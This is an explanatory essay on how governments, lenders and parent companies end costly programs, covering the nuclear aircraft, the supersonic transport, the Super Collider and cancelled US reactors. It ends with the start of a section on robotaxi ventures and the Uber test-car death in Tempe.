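China is thought to have started the first of two 600-megawatt fast reactors at Xiapu, on its south-eastern coast, in 2023. It has published very little about the reactor's performance, and American officials worry that its plutonium could go into weapons. Japan is much further behind. In 2023 its regulator approved the restart of Joyo, a small experimental reactor that had been idle since 2007, and the government chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to lead the design of a successor to Monju for the 2040s. Breeder advocates in the 1970s wrongly expected thousands of these reactors by now. But the technology works well enough in Russia that the state keeps buying it, and Superphénix, the SNR-300 and Monju cannot show whether the newer designs will be cheap or reliable.

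## How governments do end large programs: the nuclear aircraft, the US supersonic transport and the Superconducting Super Collider

Superphénix and Monju each lasted about twenty years, but the US government has ended several large programs before they produced anything. President Kennedy stopped work on a nuclear-powered bomber in 1961. Congress stopped an American rival to Concorde in 1971, and in 1993 it stopped the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Contractors fought for all three programs, and the sitting president supported the last two.

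| | Nuclear aircraft | Supersonic transport | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious official move to stop | 1956, Air Force drops the bomber | 1969, advisers' report | 1992, House vote |
| End of the program | March 1961 | May 1971 | October 1993 |
| Federal money spent | $1.04 billion | about $1 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Immediate trigger | new president's defence review | Senate refusal | House refusal |
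| Part played by danger | indirect | large | none apparent |

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946 the US military began studying an aircraft that could stay up for days without refuelling. Its jet engines would heat air with a reactor instead of by burning fuel. General Electric worked on an engine that passed the air straight through the reactor, and Pratt & Whitney worked on one that used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the air. In 1948 a group of scientists called the Lexington Project judged such an aircraft feasible. They expected its development to take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion, according to *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the early work.

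The main difficulty with the nuclear aircraft was radiation. A submarine can carry enough shielding to surround its reactor completely, but an aircraft with that much shielding would be too heavy to be useful. Designers therefore put some of the shielding around the reactor and some around the crew. This saved weight but left intense radiation outside the cockpit, where it could damage the aircraft and endanger the people servicing it. A crash could also scatter radioactive material over the surrounding land. In the 1950s a converted bomber carried a small working reactor to test the shielding, but ordinary engines powered the plane.

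GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* describes years of changing instructions. The Air Force cancelled the bomber in 1956, and the program went back to experimental work. The Defense Department took more than two years to make one decision that the Atomic Energy Commission needed. The commission feared it would develop a reactor and then learn the military had no use for it. The commission also withdrew permission for a test-flight base at its Idaho site after about $780,000 had been spent on design. By 1961 the program had cost $1.04 billion, split almost equally between the Air Force and the commission. Engines had run on nuclear heat on the ground, but nobody had built a prototype aircraft.

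Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, proposed halving work on the nuclear aircraft by keeping only one of its two engines, without choosing which. Two months later Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, proposed ending work on both to "cut our losses". He said that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote possibility and that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. General Electric disputed both claims, according to L.A. Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011), though the company stood to lose its contract.

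Missiles had taken over much of the aircraft's purpose. A bomber that could stay aloft for days would be hard to destroy in a surprise attack, but so would a submerged submarine carrying Polaris missiles. In the same message, Kennedy asked for ten more Polaris submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force kept in protected launch sites. He used missiles to justify cutting back the B-70, a conventionally powered bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound, but did not name them as his reason for ending the nuclear aircraft.

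The B-70 had already received about $800 million. Kennedy kept a few prototypes, at a further cost of $500 million, in case the country needed a new bomber. He kept less of the nuclear aircraft program. The Atomic Energy Commission would continue research on reactors and heat-resistant materials, partly with the same scientists at the same plants. This gave some potential opponents a reason to accept the decision.

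The nuclear aircraft program ended because it was failing. Kennedy did not mention radiation or crashes in his message, but danger contributed to the failure because protecting the crew made the aircraft heavier and harder to build.

### The supersonic transport

The US government began planning a supersonic transport, or SST, in 1963, soon after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. It paid about 90 percent of the cost of developing the prototypes, and the manufacturers paid the rest. Boeing was to build the aircraft in Washington State, and airlines ordered 122 of them, according to the online encyclopedia HistoryLink. Boeing's first design had wings that swung backwards for high-speed flight, but the mechanism proved too heavy and complicated. In 1969 a panel of scientists led by the physicist Richard Garwin advised President Nixon to end federal support for the prototypes. Nixon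 kept the report secret and continued to back the program.

Congress funded the SST throughout the 1960s, but in 1970, an election year, the aircraft became a national environmental issue. It would have cruised in the stratosphere, and opponents warned that exhaust from a large fleet might alter the climate or destroy some of the ozone that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. They also objected to the noise around airports and to the sonic boom, which people would hear all along the route. The jobs were concentrated around Boeing and its suppliers, while the boom could reach almost any district, so many legislators represented people who would be disturbed by the aircraft and gain little from building it.

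In December 1970 the Senate refused to fund the supersonic transport. The House still wanted to fund it, so the two chambers agreed to pay for the program until March and then vote again. The first vote below comes from the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971). The rest come from Voteview, a database of congressional votes, beginning with *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* (1971).

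| Vote in 1971 | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|
| House, 18 March | 204 | 217 |
| Senate, 24 March | 46 | 51 |
| House, 12 May | 201 | 195 |
| Senate, 19 May | 37 | 58 |

The program seemed finished after the March votes, but in May its supporters persuaded the House to revive it. They won because the number of votes against the program had fallen by 22 since March, while the number in favor had fallen by only three. A week later the Senate removed the $85.3 million that would have restarted the work, by a much larger margin than in March. In July the House settled the money for closing down the program by 307 votes to 99, according to Voteview.

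Public concern about harm probably mattered more in the SST's case than in the other two. The SST had been expensive and technically troubled for years, but Congress kept funding it until the environmental campaign began. In *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon repeated a promise that production would not begin until all environmental concerns were satisfied. Two prototypes could do little harm to the stratosphere, so a legislator who trusted him could have voted to build them and decided about a fleet later. But building them would also have created more jobs for Congress to protect.

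Cost mattered too. The manufacturers wanted the government to pay most of it, and when the government stopped, no private investor took its place. Congress could end the SST by refusing an appropriation only because the plane was not a good investment without public money. The sonic boom made it a worse investment because it would shrink the market, as it did for Concorde.

The March votes were so close that either objection could have decided them. Seven members changing sides would have saved the program in the House, and three in the Senate. The SST depended on Congress because it was commercially weak, and the environmental campaign best explains why it lost in 1971 after winning for so long.

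### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider was a Department of Energy project to smash protons together in a 54-mile oval tunnel south of Dallas. Physicists hoped the collisions would help explain the origin of matter. When construction funding began in 1990, the department expected the project to cost $5.9 billion, and a year later $8.25 billion. GAO's *Opportunity to Improve Management of Major System Acquisitions* (1996) recounts that government auditors calculated in May 1993 that the cost would exceed $11 billion. GAO blamed part of the trouble on managers who saw themselves as advocates for their projects and so had a reason to keep problems quiet.

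The House first voted to end the collider in June 1992, by 232 to 181. A week earlier members had debated a constitutional amendment to require a balanced budget, and Dennis Eckart, an Ohio Democrat, told the amendment's supporters that the collider vote was a chance to act on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Super Collider* (1992). The Senate voted 62 to 32 to keep the project, and the House gave way.

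In June 1993 a newly elected House voted against the collider again, by 280 to 150. *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat* reports that *Science* polled the members who had changed sides since 1992. Most said their vote was necessary to reduce the deficit and that they still approved of the physics, although they had little reason to criticize it to a scientific journal. In September the Senate again saved the project, by 57 to 42. AIP's *Back from the Precipice* (1993) reports that the project drew ten more opposing votes than the year before.

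This time the House insisted on ending the collider. Negotiators for the two chambers had left the collider's money in the spending bill, and John Myers, an Indiana Republican who supported the project, tried to prevent a separate vote on it. He lost 159 to 264. Against President Clinton's wishes, the House then voted 282 to 143 to send its negotiators back with instructions to end the project. The negotiators complied on 21 October. By then crews had dug 11 miles of tunnel and finished about a fifth of the project, according to *House of Representatives* in the Los Angeles Times.

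The final bill provided $640 million to shut down the collider, the same amount Clinton had requested for construction, so ending the project saved nothing in the first year. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis argued that governments short of money delay closures for this reason. The collider may have been an exception because finishing it would have cost about $9 billion more, many times the first payment for closing it.

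Having work in many states did not protect the Super Collider either, partly because the tunnel and most of the construction jobs were in Texas and some firms elsewhere had only the prospect of a contract. Silvex, a metal-plating company in Maine with 80 employees, was close to winning $65 million of work over four years when Congress acted, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Last week's votes by the U.S. House and Senate to end funding* (1993). But it had not yet hired anyone for the project whose job a legislator could defend. Even where contracts were large, legislators had to weigh them against voters' wish to see the deficit fall.

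The House voted on the space station in the same week of June 1993, and the station survived by one vote, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). Like the collider, it was expensive and over budget. But the United States had signed an agreement to build it with Canada, Japan and several European countries, while no foreign government had a comparable claim on the collider. The station also had large contractors in more places, so it is unclear which difference mattered more, and one changed vote could have ended the station too.

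### What the three cancellations share

Five conditions appear in all or most of these cases. None of them was enough to stop every program.

| Condition | Nuclear aircraft | SST | Super Collider | A program that continued anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute existed | missiles | slower airliners | smaller accelerators, in part | Superphénix |
| A new president or Congress | president | Congress, in part | Congress | Concorde in 1964 |
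| A deficit influenced the decision | little sign of it | in part | yes | Concorde in the 1960s |
| Little had been built | yes | yes | about a fifth | Clinch River |
| No treaty partner | yes | yes | yes | Monju |

A government can cancel a program more easily when a substitute serves the same purpose. Kennedy could cancel the nuclear aircraft and still promise a stronger defence. But France had cheaper water-cooled reactors throughout the life of Superphénix, and kept the project because it also wanted protection against a uranium shortage.

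New leaders have less reason to defend their predecessors' promises. In another example from the same GAO report, the Department of Energy ended five coal demonstration projects in the early 1980s, after spending $459 million, because the new administration did not think such demonstrations were the department's job. But the Senate had rejected the SST before the new Congress met, and the House had voted against the collider before the 1992 election, so in those two cases the elections may have strengthened existing opposition.

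The deficit was a leading reason for cancelling the collider, but not the other two programs. Kennedy was increasing defence spending when he cancelled the nuclear aircraft, and he wanted to spend the money on other weapons. Britain was short of money in the 1960s and still could not leave the Concorde project.

Clinch River's supporters won yearly votes for more than a decade even though the project had little to show for the money. Finishing a plant does not protect it from cancellation either, since the SNR-300 was complete when its funders gave up. None of the three cancelled programs had a treaty partner, and this is the only condition that all three met fully, but most American programs have no such partner, including many that continue.

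In each case, someone also had the power to cut off the money and was willing to use it. Both chambers of Congress must pass the same spending bill, so either can end a program by refusing to compromise. The Senate ended the SST this way, and the House ended the collider this way after backing down the year before. Kennedy ended the nuclear aircraft before a 1974 law restricted presidents' freedom to leave appropriated money unspent, whereas Carter took office after it.

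### Why famous cases mislead

Concorde and the breeders are famous partly because they lasted so long. Suppose a government starts 100 programs and ends a tenth of the survivors each year. After ten years, about 35 remain. If historians write only about those 35, readers may conclude that governments cannot end programs. The political scientist Eric Patashnik said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that people think programs are immortal because they look at the ones that survived.

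The three cancellations have the opposite selection bias, because they were chosen for having ended. They are proof that a government can stop a billion-dollar program, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

To measure that, a researcher would have to list every program above a certain cost at the time it was approved, before anyone knew how it would turn out, and then record each year whether it continued. A matching list of private projects would show whether investors stop sooner. The comparison would need to use the share of projects that end each year, because a program that has run for two years has had fewer chances to end than one that has run for twenty.

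GAO's 1996 report covers 80 major projects that the Department of Energy ran between 1980 and 1996. The department ended 31 of them before completion and finished 15, and 34 were still under way. Among projects that had reached an outcome, cancellation was therefore about twice as common as completion. That ratio overstates how often the department gave up, because some of the 34 would later be finished. But even if all of them were, the department would have ended 39 percent of the projects.

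The 31 cancelled projects had cost more than $10 billion, and about three-quarters of that went to four of them: the Super Collider, Clinch River, a plant for enriching uranium and a reactor for making weapons material. Few people have heard of the other 27. GAO gives both the original estimate and the amount spent for 24 of the 31. The department had spent less than half the original estimate on 16 of these when it stopped. This fits the idea that programs are easier to end early, but it is not proof, because every finished project also passed through that early stage.

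Broader studies also find that programs often end. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) examined federal programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress commonly restructured or ended them, especially when its membership differed greatly from that of the Congress that had created them. The study covered 2,059 programs, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Patashnik put the risk of a program being changed or ended at 4 to 5 percent a year in its first decade. By contrast, *How long do policy changes matter*, an analysis of state referendums, estimated that half of the policies were still in place after about 50 years, equivalent to losing about 1.4 percent a year. Many policies need no yearly funding, so they may be a poor guide to whether a reactor survives.

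GAO's list may omit some large projects, because the department kept no complete history and auditors had to reconstruct the figures. Completed projects also did not always succeed. The department finished a $234 million laboratory for breeder fuel in 1984, after Congress had ended Clinch River, and used it for storage and offices.

The list also doesn't classify projects by danger, so it can't show whether the government was quicker to stop hazardous ones. Some of the cancelled projects were meant to make existing sites safer, including earthquake protection for reactors and a plant at Hanford, in Washington State, that would have turned radioactive waste into glass. The department spent $418 million on the Hanford plant before cancelling it, and the waste still needed treatment.

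## Lenders withdraw: the cancelled US reactor orders after 1974

American electricity companies cancelled 100 nuclear reactors from 1972 to 1982, while the Department of Energy ended 31 major projects from 1980 to 1996. Private shareholders owned most of these companies, which had ordered ordinary water-cooled reactors to sell power. Lenders seldom refused them money outright, but raising money became so expensive that each new reactor made existing shareholders poorer. Customers also stopped needing the extra electricity.

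### How a utility paid for a reactor

A utility had a local monopoly, so a state commission set its prices. The commission let it charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a return on the plant that was serving customers. A reactor under construction wasn't serving customers yet, so commissions usually left most of its cost out of those prices until it began producing electricity. Until then, the utility paid for construction by selling bonds and shares. It added the financing costs to the cost of the reactor and expected customers to pay the total later.

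Accountants counted this accumulating charge as income, although no cash came in. By 1981 it made up almost half of the utilities' reported return to shareholders, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984). The office, which advised Congress, also found that utilities' yearly financing of new plant grew from about $10 billion in 1970 to over $28 billion in 1982. More than two-thirds of the 1982 total came from outside investors.

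Those investors became harder to satisfy. At the start of the 1970s almost 80 percent of utilities had one of the two highest credit ratings, but by 1981 fewer than a quarter did. Bond contracts typically barred a utility from borrowing more if its earnings fell below a set multiple of its interest payments, and many utilities were close to that minimum.

Utilities could still sell shares, but doing so hurt their existing shareholders. Suppose a utility has 100 shares and $1,000 of plant, and its commission lets it earn 12 percent, or $1.20 a share. If the shares sell for $7 each, it can raise $700 for new plant by selling another 100. The commission then lets it earn $204 on $1,700 of plant, but split among 200 shares that is $1.02 each. In 1981 the average utility's shares sold for about 70 percent of book value, so managers who wanted to protect their shareholders had a strong reason to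 build less.

### What six more years cost

Delay made all this worse. Suppose a reactor would cost $600 million at the prices of the day work starts, and the builders do an equal amount of work each year. Prices rise by 7 percent a year and the utility pays 10 percent on the money it raises, which are rates the Office of Technology Assessment used in one of its own examples. If construction takes T years, a dollar's worth of work done t years after the start adds this much to the final bill:

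1.07^t × 1.10^(T − t)

The first part is inflation before the work is done, and the second is interest from then until the reactor is finished.

| | Six years | Twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Work at starting prices | $600 million | $600 million |
| Added by inflation | $140 million | $325 million |
| Added by interest | $239 million | $677 million |
| Final cost | $979 million | $1,602 million |
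| Final cost in starting-year dollars | $653 million | $712 million |

The delay nearly triples the interest and raises the final cost by 64 percent, but most of that increase is inflation. In constant dollars, the slower reactor costs only 9 percent more.

The larger figure still mattered, because commissions set prices from the original dollar cost and customers paid the most in the first year. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of a $2 billion reactor that would cost customers $471 million in its first year and $268 million in its fifteenth. A small utility with a large new reactor might have to raise its prices by 20 to 30 percent at once. Elected officials came under pressure to prevent this, so investors could not be sure that customers would ever pay the reactor's full cost.

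### A hundred cancellations

*Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the US Energy Information Administration, counted a reactor as cancelled if a utility had ordered its main components and later decided not to finish it.

| Year | Ordered | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
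| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 251 | 100 |

The cancelled reactors made up 45 percent of all the nuclear capacity utilities had ever ordered. Utilities had spent about $10 billion on them, nearly 7 percent of what they spent building power stations in those years. Over the same period they cancelled only 39 coal, oil or gas units.

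Most of the cancelled reactors ended early. Builders had started work on only 18 of them, all cancelled in 1980 or later, and none of the 18 was more than 27 percent complete. Most of the Department of Energy's cancelled projects also ended early. Many other reactors were finished, and GAO noted that by the end of 1988 the government had licensed 110, which supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity.

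### Why the utilities stopped

Utilities often gave several reasons for cancelling the same reactor. They cited lower forecasts of demand for 52 of the 100 reactors, financial constraints for 44, changing regulations for 38, other sources of power becoming cheaper for 18, and a state's refusal of permission for six. A company may prefer to blame regulators or bankers rather than its own planning, so the Energy Information Administration checked the reasons against industry-wide data. It found good support for lower demand forecasts and financial constraints. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) likewise listed slower growth in demand first and difficulty in raising money second.

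Demand for electricity grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double in ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by 2.6 percent a year, and at that rate it would take 27 years to double. Most utilities had forecast demand by extending the old trend, without allowing for the effect of higher prices. Even after all the cancellations, the country's generating capacity rose from about 21 percent above peak demand to about 33 percent above it.

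The federal Tennessee Valley Authority had no trouble borrowing, but it still cancelled four reactors in 1982 because its customers would not need the power for many years. Weak demand might therefore have led privately owned utilities to cancel many of their reactors even if interest rates had stayed low. High interest rates gave them a reason to cancel reactors that they might otherwise have postponed.

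New safety rules made reactors more expensive to build. A typical reactor completed in 1971 cost about $430 per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest. One completed in 1978 cost $1,020, and the median for those due between 1983 and 1987 was $1,725. Builders had to add supports to protect pipes in earthquakes and keep records of the quality of each part. A typical design needed about 2,000 feet of cable per megawatt in 1971 and 5,000 a decade later. Construction times rose from about five years to ten, while those for coal plants hardly changed. However, some utilities chose to delay their reactors because they did not need them yet.

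Safety rules can't account for all of this increase. The same federal agency regulated Duke Power's two McGuire reactors in North Carolina, which were being built for $840 per kilowatt, and Shoreham, on Long Island, which was going to cost $3,500 per kilowatt. Northern labour was more expensive, and Duke had far more experience. Still, rules that raised the cost of every reactor could make a badly managed one impossible to finance.

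The retreat began before the best-known accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Utilities had cancelled 52 of the 100 reactors before that year, and nobody had ordered a new one since 1978. All 13 reactors ordered after 1974 were cancelled or delayed indefinitely.

The accident did make the remaining projects harder to finish. Regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and began requiring an approved evacuation plan for each site. Investors also learned that an accident could disable a reactor for years and cost more than $1 billion to clean up, with insurance covering only part of that, which gave them a financial reason to worry about safety. But interest rates were also rising to record levels, so the 48 cancellations between 1979 and 1982 cannot all be attributed to the accident.

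Danger contributed more directly to some of the earliest cancellations. Regulators had found that the ground at Malibu, in California, was unsound, and that too many people lived near a site at Perryman, in Maryland. In 1976 California banned new reactor sites until the federal government settled how to dispose of the waste, and the ban stopped two reactors planned for the desert. But most of the 100 were cancelled because they were failing, and danger contributed mainly through the cost of making them safer.

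### Who paid for the abandoned reactors

Shareholders bore only part of the loss. The Energy Information Administration examined 21 cancelled plants whose costs had come before state commissions. In 16 cases, at least one commission let the utility recover some of the money from customers, usually the original spending but no further return on it. New York allowed full recovery, while Oregon allowed none. The agency estimated that if a utility recovered the cost of a typical cancelled reactor from customers over ten years, investors would bear 28 percent of the loss, customers 30 percent and taxpayers 43 percent (figures are rounded). Taxpayers would bear their share mainly because the utility could deduct the loss from its taxable income.

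Spreading the loss this way softened the budget constraint when utilities ordered reactors, because other people would pay most of the bill if the order proved a mistake. It also made cancelling less costly for utilities. The agency thought the tax deduction encouraged them to abandon reactors at a later stage than they otherwise would have.

But a utility could also have a reason to finish a reactor that was no longer worth its remaining cost to the public. Suppose it has spent $2 billion and needs another $500 million to finish a reactor that will bring the public only $300 million in benefits. Stopping would leave the public $200 million better off. But suppose the commission will let the utility collect $2.5 billion if the reactor runs and only $1 billion if it doesn't. After paying the remaining $500 million, the utility would get $2 billion by finishing, twice what it would get by stopping.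 It can still recover the $2 billion it has already spent, even though that money is a sunk cost for the public.

Commissions could correct this by penalising late cancellations. Houston Lighting & Power cancelled its Allens Creek reactor in 1982 and asked to recover $362 million. The Texas commission disallowed $166 million because it thought the company should have stopped at least two and a half years earlier.

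Investors' caution may also have ended some useful projects. In 1983 the Energy Information Administration believed that finishing many of the cancelled reactors would have benefited the country, mostly by replacing power stations that burned oil and gas. That view was reasonable at the time, but it depended on those fuels staying expensive, and the price of oil collapsed in 1986.

### Washington, Shoreham and Seabrook

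The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency of local public utilities in Washington State, began building five reactors in the 1970s. In May 1981 its managing director recommended halting units 4 and 5 because the estimated cost of all five had reached nearly $24 billion. The system cancelled both units in January 1982. Investors had bought $2.25 billion of bonds to fund them, relying on contracts in which 88 utilities promised to pay whether or not the reactors ran. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had no authority to make that promise. The system defaulted on the bonds the next month, in what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

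Unit 1, one of the other three reactors, stopped at 60 percent complete after the system had spent $2.1 billion, according to OTA. But a federal agency, the Bonneville Power Administration, had agreed to cover that reactor's debt, and it kept paying with its own customers' money. Both projects failed commercially, with no sign that either was stopped because of danger, but bondholders lost heavily only on the one without federal backing. As with the Clinch River cost-sharing plan, investors had looked mainly at who promised to repay them, not at whether the region needed five reactors.

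Shoreham took much longer to end. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the reactor in 1966 and expected it to cost $75 million. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) recounts how the cost rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years. Ross and Staw concluded that Shoreham supported their model of escalation of commitment, in which the reasons for continuing a project change with time. A project starts because it looks profitable. When it disappoints, managers defend their earlier decisions, and later so many jobs and plans depend on it that the organisation finds it hard to stop.

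A simpler explanation is that, because of how commissions set prices, the company had the best chance of recovering its money if Shoreham ran. We can't tell from one case how much of the persistence came from this incentive and how much from managers' attachment to the project. Both probably mattered, because the incentive doesn't explain why the company kept believing it would get permission to operate.

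The serious official challenge came in 1983, when Suffolk County decided that people could not evacuate the area safely and refused to help prepare a plan. New York's governor supported the county. The reactor was essentially complete by the mid-1980s, but the company could not put it into commercial service. By the end of 1988 the company had $4 billion invested in Shoreham. It needed $575 million the following year to repay debts and pay for equipment, but its operations were bringing in only $235 million, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *LILCO*. Without a large price increase, it faced bankruptcy.

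In 1989 the company agreed to give up Shoreham and the state agreed to a series of price increases, so customers paid for much of a power station that never served them. Shoreham was failing financially, but danger contributed more to its end than to most of the other cancellations. As at Kalkar in Germany, a local government could not formally reject the reactor, so it withheld cooperation until the owner gave up.

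A hard budget constraint stopped one of the two reactors at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, and ended the lead owner's independence. Public Service Company of New Hampshire led the project, and from 1979 state law prevented it from charging customers for a reactor still under construction. By June 1982 the second unit was 15 percent complete and had cost between $600 million and $700 million. The owners stopped building it in 1984 for lack of money. They finished the first unit in 1986, but Massachusetts, whose border is a few miles away, would not help with evacuation planning. In January 1988 Public Service Company became the first large American utility to go bankrupt since the Great Depression. The completed reactor was still worth running because nearly all the spending was over, so creditors had no reason to abandon it. It began commercial operation in 1990.

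### Summer and Vogtle

No American utility started another reactor for decades. Then, in the 2000s, groups of utilities in South Carolina and Georgia each ordered two Westinghouse AP1000s, water-cooled reactors that produce about 1,100 megawatts each. South Carolina Electric & Gas and the state-owned Santee Cooper planned theirs for the V.C. Summer plant, and Georgia Power and its partners planned theirs for the Vogtle plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the Vogtle reactors on 10 February 2012, according to its *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*, and the Summer reactors a few weeks later, but both projects ran years late.

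In March 2017 Westinghouse went bankrupt because of its losses on the four reactors. On 31 July the South Carolina utilities abandoned theirs after spending about $9 billion. Danger played no apparent part in their decision. Georgia's commission voted in December to let Vogtle continue. Its reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion.

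Unlike Summer, Vogtle had federal loan guarantees. The Department of Energy had guaranteed $8.3 billion of borrowing by 2015, and it offered another $3.7 billion in September 2017, after Summer had ended and before Georgia voted. If the guarantees lowered the interest rate by one percentage point, they would save the owners $120 million a year on the full $12 billion, which is useful but small compared with an overrun of more than $16 billion.

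The guarantees may have mattered more in other ways. The extra money was certain to be available when private lenders had just seen the contractor fail. The loan terms required the owners to repay within five years if they cancelled, which made cancelling harder. The federal government also stood to lose money if the owners could not repay, so it had its own reason to want the project finished.

The two projects differed in other ways too. Georgia Power belonged to a much larger company than its South Carolina counterpart did, and its commission wanted the reactors. Santee Cooper, which owned 45 percent of the Summer project, was already deep in debt and would not continue. Both states let utilities charge customers for some financing costs during construction, so that does not explain the difference. The guarantees probably made it easier for Georgia to continue. They probably would not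 have saved Summer, whose owners would still have had to find many billions of dollars more and persuade customers to repay it.

### The two sites and federal finance in 2025 and 2026

Vogtle's new reactors are running, and Summer's may yet be finished. In 2025 Santee Cooper looked for a buyer and chose Brookfield, an investment company that had bought Westinghouse out of bankruptcy and still owns about half of it. Westinghouse staff have been scanning 5,200 boxes of construction documents to find out what the builders left behind, according to Head Topics' *Brookfield Empire Interests Resume Construction for Scrapped Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Project*. In May 2026 Brookfield chose a new joint venture with a start-up, The Nuclear Company (2026), to manage the project, but the partners had not yet made a final decision to invest. Finishing the reactors wouldn't prove that stopping in 2017 was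 wrong, because the new owners will pay much less for the existing work than it cost and expect much stronger demand.

The federal government has also become more willing to finance reactors. In October 2025 it agreed with Westinghouse's owners to help arrange financing and permits for at least $80 billion of new ones. The next month the Department of Energy lent Constellation, a power company, $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. In October 2026 it offered Vistra, another power company, up to $4.2 billion to increase the output of three existing plants if Vistra meets several conditions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*. Lending to plants that already sell electricity is much safer than lending to a half-built reactor, since the borrower has an income even if the new work runs late.

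Private customers are also taking on some of the risk. The day after the Vistra offer, Google promised to buy power for 20 years from improvements to 11 of Constellation's reactors. Such a contract protects the owner against the kind of fall in demand that ended so many orders in the 1970s, but it does not by itself pay for construction overruns.

Several companies are planning new AP1000 reactors, and regulators renewed their approval of the design in October 2026 (POWER, *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification*, 2026). The Nuclear Company has proposed a site in Kentucky for up to six (Patel, *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*, 2026). Duke Energy is preparing licence applications for two sites where utilities cancelled reactors in the early 1980s. One is in Cherokee County, South Carolina, where Duke cancelled three reactors in 1982 and 1983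 (NRC, *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*). North Carolina's commission has allowed only the preparatory work. It will require quarterly progress reports and will examine the cost, financing and customer protections before deciding whether Duke may build (T&D World, *Duke Energy, North Carolina Regulators Advance Resource Plan to Meet Growth*).

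## Parent companies withdraw: the robotaxi ventures of Uber, Ford and General Motors

Lenders took most of a decade to end the American reactor orders, but a parent company can end a venture as soon as its managers decide to. Uber, Ford and General Motors (GM) each spent years developing self-driving taxis (robotaxis) and stopped funding them between 2020 and 2024. A test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had killed a pedestrian, and a robotaxi from GM's Cruise had dragged one along the road. Argo AI, which Ford controlled jointly with Volkswagen, shut down without having had a fatal accident.

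| | Uber ATG | Argo AI | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious call to stop or cut back | March 2018, manager's email | none made public | August 2023, state request to halve the fleet |
| Decision to end | 7 December 2020 | 26 October 2022 | 10 December 2024 |
| Money | about $2.5 billion spent | at least $3.6 billion committed, partly in kind | more than $10 billion spent |
| Immediate trigger | Uber's plan to break even in 2021 | Ford moved its spending elsewhere | GM would not pay for expansion |
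| Part played by danger | indirect | none apparent | large but indirect |

### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when one of ATG's modified Volvos hit and killed her at 39 miles an hour. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash almost second by second. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules.

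The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never predicted her path correctly, partly because it did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. ATG had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, which left any hard braking to the human operator. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

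The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed ATG's poor safety culture. The previous autumn, ATG had cut the crew of each car from two people to one so it could run more cars. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. It employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety manager. In less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though it seldom checked the videos. The technology news site The Information later reported that five days before the crash, ATG manager Robbie Miller had emailed senior colleagues, warning that the cars were having too many accidents and urging ATG to cut the fleet sharply.

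ATG halted testing in every city the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the company settled with Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. In December 2018, ATG returned to public roads with two operators per car and Volvo's braking system switched on. It drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Its simulations suggested that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact in Tempe and prevented the crash. In November 2019, it was still confined to the Pittsburgh loop.

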